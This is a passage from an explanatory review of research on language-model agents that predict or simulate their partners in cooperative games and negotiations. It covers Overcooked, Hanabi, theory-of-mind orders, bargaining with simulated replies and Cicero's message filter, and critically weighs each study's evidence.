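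PlanReAct is a better control for Hypothetical Minds than an agent that answers at once, because it also plans. But an episode of the competitive game cost about 10 dollars with Hypothetical Minds and 4 dollars with PlanReAct, so some of Hypothetical Minds' advantage may come from extra computation.

The researchers also ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the agent. Asking the model for its hypothesis and its plan in separate calls worked better than asking for everything at once, and scoring the hypotheses improved the results again. Showing the model its best earlier hypotheses so that it could refine them helped most against the opponent that countered its last move.

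The most informative variant kept the scoring and refinement but dropped the instructions to think about the other player. In the example Cross and colleagues print, it writes strategies for itself instead of theories about the opponent. It did very well against opponents that adapted but struggled against ones that played the same move every time. So modelling the other player accounted for part of the advantage, but testing and revising ideas in general could replace it in some cases. The researchers ran these ablations only on the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the results don't show which component helped the two cooks.

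### Looking several moves ahead

In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (2026), Jing, Li and colleagues tested an agent that compares the likely consequences of every available move. It plays Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share one score. One language model predicts the partner's next action from examples of what the partner did in earlier situations. A second predicts how the kitchen will change and whether the pair will score. The models were not trained on the game and learn about the partner only from these examples. For each available action, the agent runs ten simulations (rollouts), choosing its own later moves at random, and takes the action whose best rollout scored highest.

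Both cooks move at the same time, but the partner can respond to the results of the agent's action a moment later. The rollouts include these responses, so the method is much closer to simulating replies than a single forecast is.

Oddly, the agent scores an action by its best rollout instead of the average. This makes sense for the agent's own later moves, since it can choose the good ones, but it can't choose the partner's. If the partner has only a 10% chance of fetching a dish at the right moment, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent rollouts will include it, and the agent may plan as if it could count on the dish.

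Even so, the method worked fairly well. Jing and colleagues used a small model with 7 billion parameters and ran 50 episodes in each of five kitchens. The planner's partners, all unfamiliar to it, were programs that imitate recorded human play and the rival agents in the study. The planner generally scored higher than both the agents trained specially for the game and the other language-model agents. Its advantage was especially large in one of the player positions in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass ingredients to each other. Its scores were broadly similar with four other models of about the same size.

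The methods in these comparisons use very different amounts of computation. With six actions and ten rollouts for each, simulating a single step takes 120 model calls. Performance also tended to rise as the number of rollouts increased from 1 to 20, so the amount of computation affects the results.

Jing and colleagues dealt with this problem much better in a second experiment. They kept the planner and the number of rollouts the same and replaced only the partner model, either with random guessing or with copying the partner's action from the most similar past situation. The original model predicted the partner's action correctly 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen, compared with about 17% for random guessing and 14% to 24% for copying. The team's score fell with either replacement. This isolates the effect of prediction and shows that predictions can be useful even when nearly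 half of them are wrong.

However, both replacements were close to chance. A planner that models its partner as moving at random may do worse than one that ignores the partner or assumes it will stand still. The drop in score therefore combines the benefit of a decent forecast with the harm of a very bad one.

### Asking for a prediction or training for it

Prompting an agent to predict its partner has quite different effects from training it to do so. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. During training, a second copy of the model plays the partner and writes out its reasoning. The system summarises that reasoning as ten vectors, or lists of numbers, taken from the model's internal states. The agent learns to produce similar vectors from what it can see itself. When it later plays with a new partner,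 it generates ten such vectors before it reasons and acts. The training rewards the agent only for matching the vectors, not for scoring well in the game.

The table gives average scores in three Overcooked kitchens, with 30 games in each. The last column shows how often each agent correctly predicted the partner's next action from six options in a separate 300-question test.

| Agent | What it adds | Score | Correct predictions |
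|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 94.7 | 55.3% |
| Prompted | An instruction to reason about the partner | 96.4 | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency | Three lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 98.7 | 57.7% |
| Trained in words | Training to write a summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 | 61.3% |
| ToM2Vec | Training to predict the vectors | 106.7 | 64.0% |
| Oracle | The partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 | Not tested |

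The oracle gained 23 points from knowing what the partner would do. Prompting gained less than 2 points, and ToM2Vec gained about half as much as the oracle. Self-consistency, which doesn't involve theory of mind, did slightly better than the prompt that asked about the partner. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a prompt of this kind needs to be compared with ordinary extra reasoning before its gains are credited to modelling the partner. A prompting method that adjusts to the partner's order of theory of mind averaged 98.9, about the same as self-consistency.

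The prompt to consider the partner failed here because it hardly improved Qwen3-8B's predictions, so the model had little new information to act on. GPT-4, by contrast, could predict the alternating program's moves but didn't use those predictions.

The agent that learned to describe its partner in words was 6 percentage points better than the untrained model at predicting its partner's next action, but scored only 3 points more in the kitchen. ToM2Vec predicted slightly better than that agent and scored 9 points more. Accuracy on this test evidently doesn't determine how well an agent plays. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that the vectors can represent several possible intentions at once, while a sentence tends to commit the agent to one. This is plausible, but the training could also have improved the agent's play in some way unrelated to the partner.

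The extra computation during play is probably not the explanation, because the vectors add only about 10% to the response time. To check that the vectors contain information about the partner, Sivakumaran and colleagues derived some from the wrong kitchen or from a partner trying to sabotage the game. These were worse at predicting the real partner's reasoning, but the researchers didn't measure whether teams using them made fewer soups. Swapping the vectors during a game, or training on vectors unrelated to the partner, would be a more direct test.

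The benefit carried over to unfamiliar partners, though by different amounts. ToM2Vec raised the team's average by 17 points alongside GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and by about 8 alongside Gemma-4. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, it raised the average from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. It also increased the share of successful deals in a six-party negotiation from 62% to 71%. This increase is described as significant in the main text, but the p-values in the appendix are 0.078 against the untrained model and 0.607 against the prompted one, so 100 negotiations were too few to tell whether the increase was real.

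### Which models benefit

ToM2Vec has only one base model, so it can't show whether a stronger model would gain as much. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) compares five base models. In its simulation, three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a city, and the team's score is the average health of the districts after each agent has taken seven turns. One version of the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. A second version wrote down their own beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

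GPT-4o scored highly in every version. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower but improved when it had both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with predictions about the others alone, and got worse when its own beliefs were added. Weaker models so have more to gain from good predictions, but Kostka and Chudziak also observed that these models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated badly as a result.

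The version with only internal beliefs is a useful control because it adds reasoning without adding a partner model. The comparison is uneven, though, because the logic program gives the agent up to three attempts to correct itself. The study also reports neither formal significance tests nor the number of trials, so the differences between models are suggestive at best.

The task may also make prediction look less useful than it is. The agents take turns and post their planned actions where all the others can read them, so an agent that has read that its teammate is heading for the second district has little reason to predict that move.

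## Does deeper reasoning about the partner help more?

Most of the agents in the last section predicted their partner without considering that the partner might also be predicting them. In several studies, adding this further layer of reasoning made language-model agents no better, or even worse. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, argue that two agents coordinate well when the depths of their reasoning fit together, and that reasoning more deeply can make the fit worse.

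### Orders 0, 1 and 2

Mu and colleagues define the order of theory of mind recursively. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and picks the move that looks best in the current state $s$. An agent of any higher order $k$ works out what an order-$(k-1)$ partner would do and picks the best response to that:

$$\pi^{(0)}(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad \pi^{(k)}(s)=\arg\max_a Q\big(s,\hat a^{(k-1)},a\big)$$

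Here $Q$ is the expected shared payoff and $\hat a^{(k-1)}$ is the predicted move of an order-$(k-1)$ partner. To make this prediction, an order-2 agent simulates a partner that is simulating an order-0 agent.

In their simplest test, two players choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The players can't talk, and they remember only the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A and got nothing.

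| Agent | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Choose A again | Moves to B |
| Order 1 | Move to B, as an order-0 agent would | Stays on A |
| Order 2 | Stay on A, as an order-1 agent would | Moves to B |

Two order-1 agents both stay on A in every round because each expects the other to move. Two order-0 agents both move to B, then both move back to A, and never score. But when an order-0 agent plays an order-1 agent, the order-0 agent moves to B and the order-1 agent stays on A. Each then has a reason to repeat its choice, so they score in every round.

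Akata and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make a single prediction about its partner, which makes it an order-1 agent. The prompt worked when the partner was an ordinary copy of GPT-4 that never compromised, but two prompted copies might both have yielded and failed to coordinate.

The table also shows that order 2 behaves exactly like order 0 in this game. By the same reasoning, order 3 would behave like order 1. Two agents therefore coordinate whenever one has an odd order and the other has an even order, including when their orders are three apart.

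Mu and colleagues ran each pair of agents 30 times, using Llama 3.3 70B. Each game lasted 15 rounds, for a maximum score of 75 points. Every game started from a clash, because a random start would have let about half the pairs coordinate by luck. In a second version, the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option. The researchers also used a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen in which the agents had up to 100 steps to deliver a soup. Where the table gives two numbers, there is one for each way of assigning player positions.

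| Orders of the two agents | Points, one-round memory | Points, longer memory | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0, 22.0 | 95.0, 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 44.2, 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 48.9, 51.0 |

Pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one did far better in both tasks. In two navigation games, they also reached their targets in 6 to 8 moves, while the other pairs averaged 23 to 30 of the 30 allowed. Deeper reasoning alone brought no benefit. In the kitchen task, pairs with orders 1 and 2 were slightly slower than pairs with orders 0 and 1.

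In all of these games, two agents do badly when they do the same thing at the same time. An agent could avoid this more simply, without theory of mind, by repeating its choice after every success and tossing a coin after every clash to decide whether to switch. In the two-option game, it would have a 50% chance of ending the deadlock in each round, whether its partner was one of these fixed-order agents or a copy of itself. On average it would lose one round and score 70 points. Mu and colleagues did not test such an agent, although chance already helps in their longer-memory version. Two order-0 agents there switch back and forth together until the counts for A and B are about equal, and then a random choice by the model occasionally ends the deadlock.

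### Estimating the partner's depth

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't know which order of theory of mind will fit that partner. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent keeps three simulated partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and treats each as an expert on what the real partner will do. In every round, all three predict the partner's move, the agent responds to one of the predictions, and the partner's actual move shows which were right.

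The researchers tried two standard rules for picking an expert. Follow-the-Leader counts each expert's mistakes and follows the one with the fewest. Hedge gives each expert a weight $w_k$, which starts at 1, and picks an expert at random with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round it updates the weights:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\,e^{-\ell_k}$$

where $\ell_k$ is 1 if expert $k$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. A mistake therefore cuts a weight by 63%. If only the order-1 expert is right in the first two rounds, its chance of being picked rises from 33% to 58% and then to 79%.

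Using Follow-the-Leader, the agent scored 75 points with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with partners of order 1. One would expect these scores if the agent starts by trusting the order-0 expert, because with an order-1 partner it would then stay put, clash once, and switch to the right expert.

Two copies of this agent scored 0. Both start by assuming that the other will move, so both stay. Each then concludes that its partner is of order 1 and will stay again, so both move. Now all three experts have made one mistake, and the cycle begins again. Two copies with Hedge scored 68 points with one-round memory and 64 with longer memory, because random picks eventually lead them to act differently. The benefit here probably comes from the randomness, since these scores are no better than tossing a coin and neither copy has a fixed order for the other to discover.

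Overcooked provides better evidence for the adaptive agent. The agent finished in about 44 to 58 steps with every fixed-order partner, and two copies playing together took about 51 steps with either rule. In cross-play, which tests agents with partners built differently, the adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, while fixed-order agents averaged 56 to 65. But a reinforcement-learning agent that doesn't estimate its partner's order also averaged 49.

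Mu and colleagues expected fit to matter less when more combinations of moves succeed and when agents choose less predictably. To check, they added a third option to the matrix game, still paying 5 points each for different choices, and raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. With one-round memory, the poorly fitting pairs now scored between 41 and 66 points, and the well-fitting pairs between 47 and 74. The lowest-scoring well-fitting pair, orders 1 and 2, scored below the 50 points expected from two players choosing at random. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

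### Choosing partners who fit

An agent could also keep its own theory-of-mind order and change its partners. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a manager agent and four engineer agents who wrote code together over five rounds. They reported that managers of order 1 cooperated better than managers of order 2, but not when managers could choose their engineers.

The cooperation score, though, only measures how well a manager predicts its engineers. On the HumanEval programming problems, order-1 managers scored higher than order-2 managers in the final round with all five language models. On the MBPP programming problems, they scored higher with only one model, tied with two and scored lower with two. These results show at most that order-2 managers were somewhat worse at predicting their engineers.

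The matching procedure ranks engineers by how closely their actions fit the manager's predictions. With matching, order-2 managers equalled or overtook order-1 managers by the final round on HumanEval. Scores rose for both kinds of manager, but choosing predictable engineers will almost inevitably raise the share of actions that the manager predicts correctly.

Code quality is a more independent test. Teams with matching and an order-2 manager passed 90.0% of tests at the first attempt on HumanEval, compared with 87.2% for an order-1 manager and 85.4% for a standard team without matching or theory of mind. The ranking was the same on MBPP. Shao and colleagues don't give these pass rates for managers who reason about their engineers but can't choose them, so the separate effect of matching is unknown.

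Shao and colleagues suggest that order-2 agents "overthink" and become too cautious. They give an example from a debate about the death penalty. An order-1 debater plans an argument that complements those it expects from its teammates. An order-2 debater expects its own arguments to prompt related ones from its teammates, so it decides to raise new issues. Shao and colleagues call this worse cooperation, but it could just as well be a sensible division of labour.

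### Evidence from card games

Guandan is a Chinese card game in which two teams of two compete to get rid of their cards. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (Yim, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts on seven language models. The basic prompt asked for a plan without analysing the other players. The first-order prompt had the model infer everyone's cards and strategies from their past play, and the second-order prompt also had it consider what opponents might believe about its intentions. Games were scored from −4 to +4 points.

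GPT-4 averaged 1.26 points with the basic prompt, 1.39 with the first-order prompt and 2.17 with the second-order prompt. Almost all of the increase from the first-order to the second-order prompt came from games against DanZero+, a strong program trained by reinforcement learning, where GPT-4's score rose from −3.14 to −0.88. All seven models did better against DanZero+ with the second-order prompt than with the first-order one. Against a simple rule-based opponent, two did better, four did worse and one stayed the same.

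This suggests that a second layer helps more against a sophisticated opponent. But the added instruction was about deceiving or outguessing opponents, so the gain is weak evidence of better cooperation between teammates. Each score also comes from only 40 games. A tool that narrowed the model's options to five promising moves raised GPT-3.5's average by about 2.6 to 2.8 points, while the theory-of-mind prompts added at most about 0.5.

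Hanabi is a better test of cooperation, because all the players share one score. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 Turbo interpret its partner's actions before choosing its own. It scored 13.3 out of 25 with this step and 10.3 without it. A separate step, in which the model checked its chosen move for fatal errors, added 6 points, twice as much. In a game where two agents flee from a pursuer, interpreting the partner raised the success rate from 50% to 83%. The game was tried only three times from each of two starting positions, so these rates probably represent three and five successes out of six.

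An agent can correctly identify what its partner wants and still choose the wrong action. Agashe and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about difficult moments in these games. GPT-4 Turbo did well on questions about the partner's intentions and needs, but even the best model chose the right joint move less than 40% of the time.

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared first- and second-order reasoning in Hanabi, using teams of five copies of a model. For every hint, the player giving it wrote down the hint's purpose and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient then wrote down its actual interpretation. A model judge scored how well the interpretation matched the purpose (first order) and how well the expected interpretation matched the actual one (second order).

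Across 14 models, the first-order score correlated with the game score at 0.76 and the second-order score at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize first-order reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. With only 14 models, a standard test for comparing two such correlations gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference may be chance. Stronger models may also be better at both the game and the written explanations, without one causing the other.

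The second-order measure matches reply simulation more closely, since the sender has to predict how the partner will interpret a message. Every model scored lower on it than on interpreting hints. DeepSeek-R1, which had the best game score, got 68 out of 100 for predicting interpretations and 87 for interpreting. Poor predictions would limit the benefit of simulating replies, but the correlation doesn't show that better predictions would be useless.

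### Why do higher orders fail?

One explanation is that models can't do the recursive reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reasoning is harder than older tests suggested. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but if all four people watched the cake move together, a single event settles the answer. The paper reports that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, depended on four different events.

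Four current models answered questions about new stories written so that every layer depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, they averaged 73.5% on first-order questions, 44.6% on second-order and 20.0% on fourth-order. With it, they reached 60.5% on fourth-order questions. In two smaller models, at least half of the wrong fourth-order answers were correct answers to a shallower version of the question. An agent prompted for second-order reasoning may therefore sometimes be doing first-order reasoning, which makes the results from Guandan and the coding teams harder to interpret.

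Ordinary code can do part of this reasoning. When You and colleagues had a model list who had seen what, and had a program work out the nested beliefs from that list, accuracy on fourth-order questions rose to 70.3% without extended reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they applied the program's rules themselves. These two models seem to struggle mainly with keeping track of who knows what.

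In Mu and colleagues' matrix game, whether order-2 reasoning worked depended on the partner. In the version with one round of memory, order-2 agents scored a perfect 75 with order-1 partners and 0 with order-0 partners. A failure of recursion can't explain these results, because each order-2 agent is built from separate simulated agents, so the model never has to answer one deeply nested question.

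Only some of these failures involve over-reasoning. An order-2 agent reasons too deeply for an order-0 partner, but two order-0 agents also fail, and neither reasons about the other at all. A classic guessing game shows how reasoning too deeply can be a mismatch. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all pick 0. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment in which people's first guesses clustered near 37. If the average is 37, the best guess is about 25, so a player who picks 0 has overestimated how deeply the others reason.

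Mismatched reasoning depth is therefore the best explanation for the matrix game result, but it probably explains less in richer tasks. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a study of 17 language models in Hanabi, found that gradually replacing players with stronger ones improved the team's score, whatever the number of players. If matching depth mattered more than skill, some of those replacements should have lowered the score.

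The value of estimating a partner's order also depends on whether that order stays the same. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes in a repeated game where players contribute to a shared pot. People typically contribute less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo interprets this as a fixed depth of reasoning that doesn't respond to what the other players do. The study is a working draft on one older family of models, and it infers depth from contributions, which other factors can also affect. If the interpretation is right, an adaptive agent could identify such a partner within a few rounds, while two copies of the same model could stay mismatched for the whole game. People are harder to match because they revise their expectations as they play, so an estimate from the early rounds may soon be out of date.

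## Does simulating replies to several offers improve negotiation?

An agent can know what its partner wants and still make a poor offer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, and in some runs one or both also received a ranked list of the other's. The written reasoning of agents that received a list shows they understood it and considered it early on. Yet when only the seller had a list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. The seller often used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer without getting enough in return.

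When both agents had a list, the joint payoff rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each party's ideal deal is worth 1 and its worst acceptable deal 0. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

These agents wrote one offer at a time and never compared the likely replies to several offers. With reply simulation, ordinary code chooses the offer that led to the best simulated outcome, so the model doesn't have to work out how to use its knowledge. Liu and colleagues' bargaining agent tests this most directly. It drafts an offer for each of five strategies and sends the one with the highest simulated payoff for itself.

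### A sale and an exchange

Liu and colleagues used two games. In the first, a seller with a production cost of 43 meets a buyer with a budget of 63, and each knows only its own number. At a price of $p$, the seller earns $p-43$ and the buyer earns $63-p$. Without a deal, both get nothing. Every deal has a joint payoff of 20, so an agent can gain without hurting its partner only by making a deal that would otherwise have failed.

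In the second game, the agent has 25 units of resource X, worth 0.5 each to it, and 5 units of Y, worth 2.5 each. The partner has 5 units of X, worth 2.5 each to it, and 25 units of Y, worth 0.5 each, so both can gain by trading. Three possible trades show how much their gains depend on the terms.

| Trade | Agent's gain | Partner's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 X for 15 Y | 30 | 30 | 60 |
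| 25 X for 25 Y | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 X for 25 Y | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A selfish agent prefers the full swap to the smaller one, and that choice also helps its partner. But it would most prefer the third trade, which leaves the partner with nothing.

Each negotiation, or episode, lasts at most 10 turns. The same two agents then start another, and both remember all the earlier episodes. Memory alone is not enough to make ordinary agents improve. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 episodes of the sale, their payoffs in the last five were mostly similar to those in the first five. No fixed personality, such as "cunning" or "fair", did best against all the others.

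### Learning the partner's habits

The method adapts fictitious play, a procedure game theorists have studied since the 1950s. A player counts how often its partner has made each move and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Suppose a seller has accepted three of a buyer's ten bids of 48 and nine of its ten bids of 52. An accepted bid earns the buyer 15 points at 48 and 11 points at 52, so bidding 48 is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points on average and bidding 52 is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The buyer therefore bids 52 and then updates the counts.

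The "smooth" version adds some random noise to the choice, which makes the player harder to exploit. It comes with a guarantee about regret, the amount by which the player falls short of the best fixed move in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,b_t)$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' moves in episode $t$, and $r$ is the player's payoff. If the noise shrinks at the right rate, expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average expected regret per episode approaches zero even if the partner keeps changing its behaviour.

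Counting doesn't work for conversation because messages rarely repeat, and no agent can search every possible sentence for the best response. Liu and colleagues replace the counts with a partner model given the earlier episodes, and the full search with a choice among five drafts. They also leave out the added noise because generating and simulating the drafts is already random. The classical procedure's guarantee may not hold for this approximation.

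The guarantee is also limited as a measure of cooperation because regret treats the partner's moves as fixed, ignoring how the partner would have behaved if the agent had treated it differently. The rollouts have the same limitation because they stop at the end of the current episode. A buyer that could get a very low price today ignores the possibility that the seller will remember it and bargain harder tomorrow. An agent with one-step lookahead makes the same mistake in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

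The partner model is prompted to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent when it is unsure how the partner would reply. This deliberate bias comes from reinforcement learning, where optimism encourages an agent to explore. A buyer that has never bid 46 has no evidence about how the seller would respond, and if a cautious partner model predicts a refusal, the buyer will never find out. An optimistic model leads the buyer to try the bid. If the seller refuses, the refusal goes into the record and the next forecast should be more realistic.

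This makes sense only if the agent has later episodes in which to use what it learns. In a single negotiation, the same instruction would tend to make the agent demand too much, as would any partner model that overstates the chance of acceptance. Liu and colleagues report no separate test without the instruction, so its contribution is unknown.

### What the simulated replies added

The baseline is direct play, in which the model writes one message and sends it. Liu and colleagues compared this with their full method and four simpler alternatives:

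- Extra thinking turns on the model's own reasoning mode.
- Scoring alone generates several drafts and has a model pick the most promising one from the history, without simulating any replies.
- Single-chain simulation has one model run the whole loop within a single stretch of reasoning.
- Unstructured candidates keeps the separate partner model and the rollouts but draws the five drafts independently from one prompt, without first thinking of five strategies.

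The table shows how much each method added to the agent's own payoff compared with direct play. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.3, and their partners ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each result is an average over 10 runs. Llama has no reasoning mode, so it has no result for extra thinking.

| Agent and role | Extra thinking | Scoring alone | Single-chain simulation | Unstructured candidates | Full method |
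|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, buyer | 2.02 ± 1.39 | 0.68 ± 1.56 | 0.04 ± 2.05 | −1.16 ± 0.98 | 3.02 ± 1.51 |
| Claude, seller | −1.47 ± 2.05 | 2.06 ± 1.75 | 1.36 ± 1.54 | 2.78 ± 1.67 | 2.80 ± 2.06 |
| Claude, first in exchange | 27.45 ± 6.18 | 20.69 ± 7.19 | 16.76 ± 6.78 | 28.00 ± 6.01 | 30.65 ± 6.34 |
| Claude, second in exchange | −0.71 ± 1.16 | 1.56 ± 0.40 | −11.15 ± 6.05 | 0.19 ± 0.56 | 1.92 ± 0.68 |
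| Qwen, buyer | −0.42 ± 0.94 | 4.06 ± 1.62 | 2.58 ± 1.65 | 1.60 ± 1.49 | 10.04 ± 2.03 |
| Qwen, seller | 11.18 ± 2.00 | 18.10 ± 1.97 | 11.12 ± 2.01 | 11.62 ± 1.93 | 18.54 ± 2.46 |
| Qwen, first in exchange | −7.17 ± 5.15 | −0.05 ± 5.94 | −4.54 ± 5.91 | 1.95 ± 7.59 | 8.95 ± 6.23 |
| Qwen, second in exchange | 16.89 ± 4.80 | 24.66 ± 2.85 | 9.17 ± 5.33 | 26.14 ± 1.16 | 29.65 ± 0.33 |
| Llama, buyer | – | −1.82 ± 1.88 | 0.30 ± 2.47 | −1.78 ± 1.62 | 4.80 ± 1.68 |
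| Llama, seller | – | 10.64 ± 2.44 | 5.28 ± 3.11 | −1.28 ± 2.44 | 14.74 ± 3.13 |
| Llama, first in exchange | – | −3.84 ± 6.41 | −16.26 ± 5.10 | 5.95 ± 4.57 | 13.27 ± 4.84 |
| Llama, second in exchange | – | 9.55 ± 5.88 | 10.34 ± 4.96 | 7.92 ± 5.62 | 6.08 ± 5.83 |

The full method has the highest average in 11 of the 12 rows, but its lead varies a lot. As a buyer, Qwen gained 10.04 with it, clearly more than the 4.06 it gained with scoring alone. Claude gained 3.02 as a buyer with the full method and 2.02 with extra thinking, but the intervals overlap. As a seller, Claude did almost as well with unstructured candidates as with the full method. When Llama went second in the exchange, the full method did worst of the four methods.

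Liu and colleagues don't define the ± values, so it is hard to tell exactly how uncertain each comparison is. The intervals for the full method and the best alternative don't overlap in three rows (Qwen as buyer, Qwen going second and Llama as buyer), but they do in all the others. The overall pattern is more convincing than most individual rows. If the full method and scoring alone were equally good, one of them would win at least 11 of 12 independent comparisons only about 0.6% of the time.

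The published table also gives no unit. If the numbers are points, Qwen must have earned almost nothing as a seller with direct play, because its gain of 18.54 is close to the 20 points at stake. Scoring alone produced nearly all of that gain, so the simulated replies added little.

Single-chain simulation comes second once and first once in this table, although Liu and colleagues say it is often the second-best method. The best of the four alternatives is usually unstructured candidates (five rows) or scoring alone (four rows). Their statement fits a separate test much better, in which a Gemini agent bargained over the sale with partners that ran on Claude, Qwen and Llama. Single-chain simulation came second in five of those six comparisons. The full method came first in all six, although its lead was negligible when Gemini bought from Llama (5.56 against 5.41).

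### Different drafts or better forecasts?

Two of the comparisons help explain where the gains come from. Scoring alone omits the simulated replies but apparently still uses drafts based on different strategies. The method with unstructured candidates simulates replies to drafts that aren't based on those strategies.

In the sale, averaged over the three models and both roles, the full method beat scoring alone by 3.4 and unstructured candidates by 7.0. Having distinct offers to choose from therefore mattered more in this game than simulating the replies to them. In three of the six sale rows, simulating replies to unstructured drafts was worse than direct play. This may be because the drafts were so alike that the differences between their simulated payoffs were mostly noise, and the agent picked whichever draft happened to get the best rollout. Liu and colleagues found that brainstorming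 strategies first made both the wording and the proposed prices more varied.

The order is reversed in the exchange, where the full method beat scoring alone by 6.3 and unstructured candidates by 3.4. A simulated reply may be more useful there because the two sides can trade in many more ways than they can set a price, so it is harder to judge an offer just by looking at it.

Ordinary extra thinking was much less reliable, and lowered the agent's payoff in four of the eight rows that include it. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues similarly found that a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably improve bargaining results in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models.

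The full method uses far more computation than direct play, though. Depending on the model, it used 5.5 to 13 times as many tokens with four drafts and 13 to 29 times as many with ten. Gemini used about 25,000 tokens with direct play, 280,000 with four drafts and 710,000 with ten. Its payoff gain was 4.3 with two drafts, 12.1 with four and 12.7 with ten, so going from four drafts to ten more than doubled the tokens but added only 0.6 to the gain. Qwen's gain also levelled off at about four drafts, and Llama's at about six. Liu and colleagues don't give token counts for the alternatives in the large table, so some of the full method's lead over scoring alone may come from the extra computation.

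They also checked the partner model more directly, by comparing the draft it ranked first with the one that came first when the real partner supplied the replies. With five drafts, a random choice would agree 20% of the time. Agreement rose as the partner model was given more episodes, but the rates appear only in charts. The measure is useful because it ignores errors that don't affect the agent's choice. It is also strict, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal offers counts as an error even though it barely affects the agent's result.

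### Does the partner gain too?

All the payoffs above are the agent's own, so in the sale we can't tell from them whether the pair did better. If a buyer earns 5 more points because the price fell, the seller earns 5 fewer, but if the buyer earns more because fewer negotiations fail, both may gain. To distinguish these cases, we would need the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, which the tables don't include. That share fell when Lewis and colleagues' negotiator used rollouts in negotiations with people, so we can't assume that simulation leads to more deals.

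The exchange is a better test for joint gains. Liu and colleagues compared pairs in which neither agent, one agent or both used their method. They report that the joint payoff was highest when both did, and take this to suggest that extra computation can lead to more efficient outcomes. That is plausible even though each agent selects offers selfishly. An agent that compares a swap of 15 units with a swap of 25 will choose the larger one for its own benefit, and its partner gains just as much.

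However, the result appears only in a chart, and the text doesn't give its size. The joint payoff also doesn't show how the two sides divided it. In the trades above, a gain of 30 each and a gain of 60 for one side have the same total. A pair in which both agents simulate also uses the most computation, so it should be compared with a pair in which both agents use scoring alone. The chart is evidence that selfish simulation need not destroy joint value when the partner can also simulate, but only weak evidence that the value comes from modelling the partner.

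### Cicero and the messages it didn't send

Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, also checked a message's likely effects before sending it. In Diplomacy, seven players make alliances in private conversations, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win, so the alliances tend to end in betrayal.

According to Meta (2022), Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to predict how the other players were likely to act, then formed a plan. A language model wrote messages to fit that plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) explains that Cicero also recalculated what the players would probably do after each draft message, and discarded the draft if this made its plan less valuable. This filter could, for example, stop Cicero from telling an enemy where it was about to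 attack.

Cicero's message filter is related to reply simulation but weaker. Cicero predicted the moves that would follow a message, not the partner's written reply, and the filter removed harmful drafts without searching for the most helpful one.

Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. To find out how much its messages contributed, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Only three copies in each game could send messages. The researchers varied whether those three wrote freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

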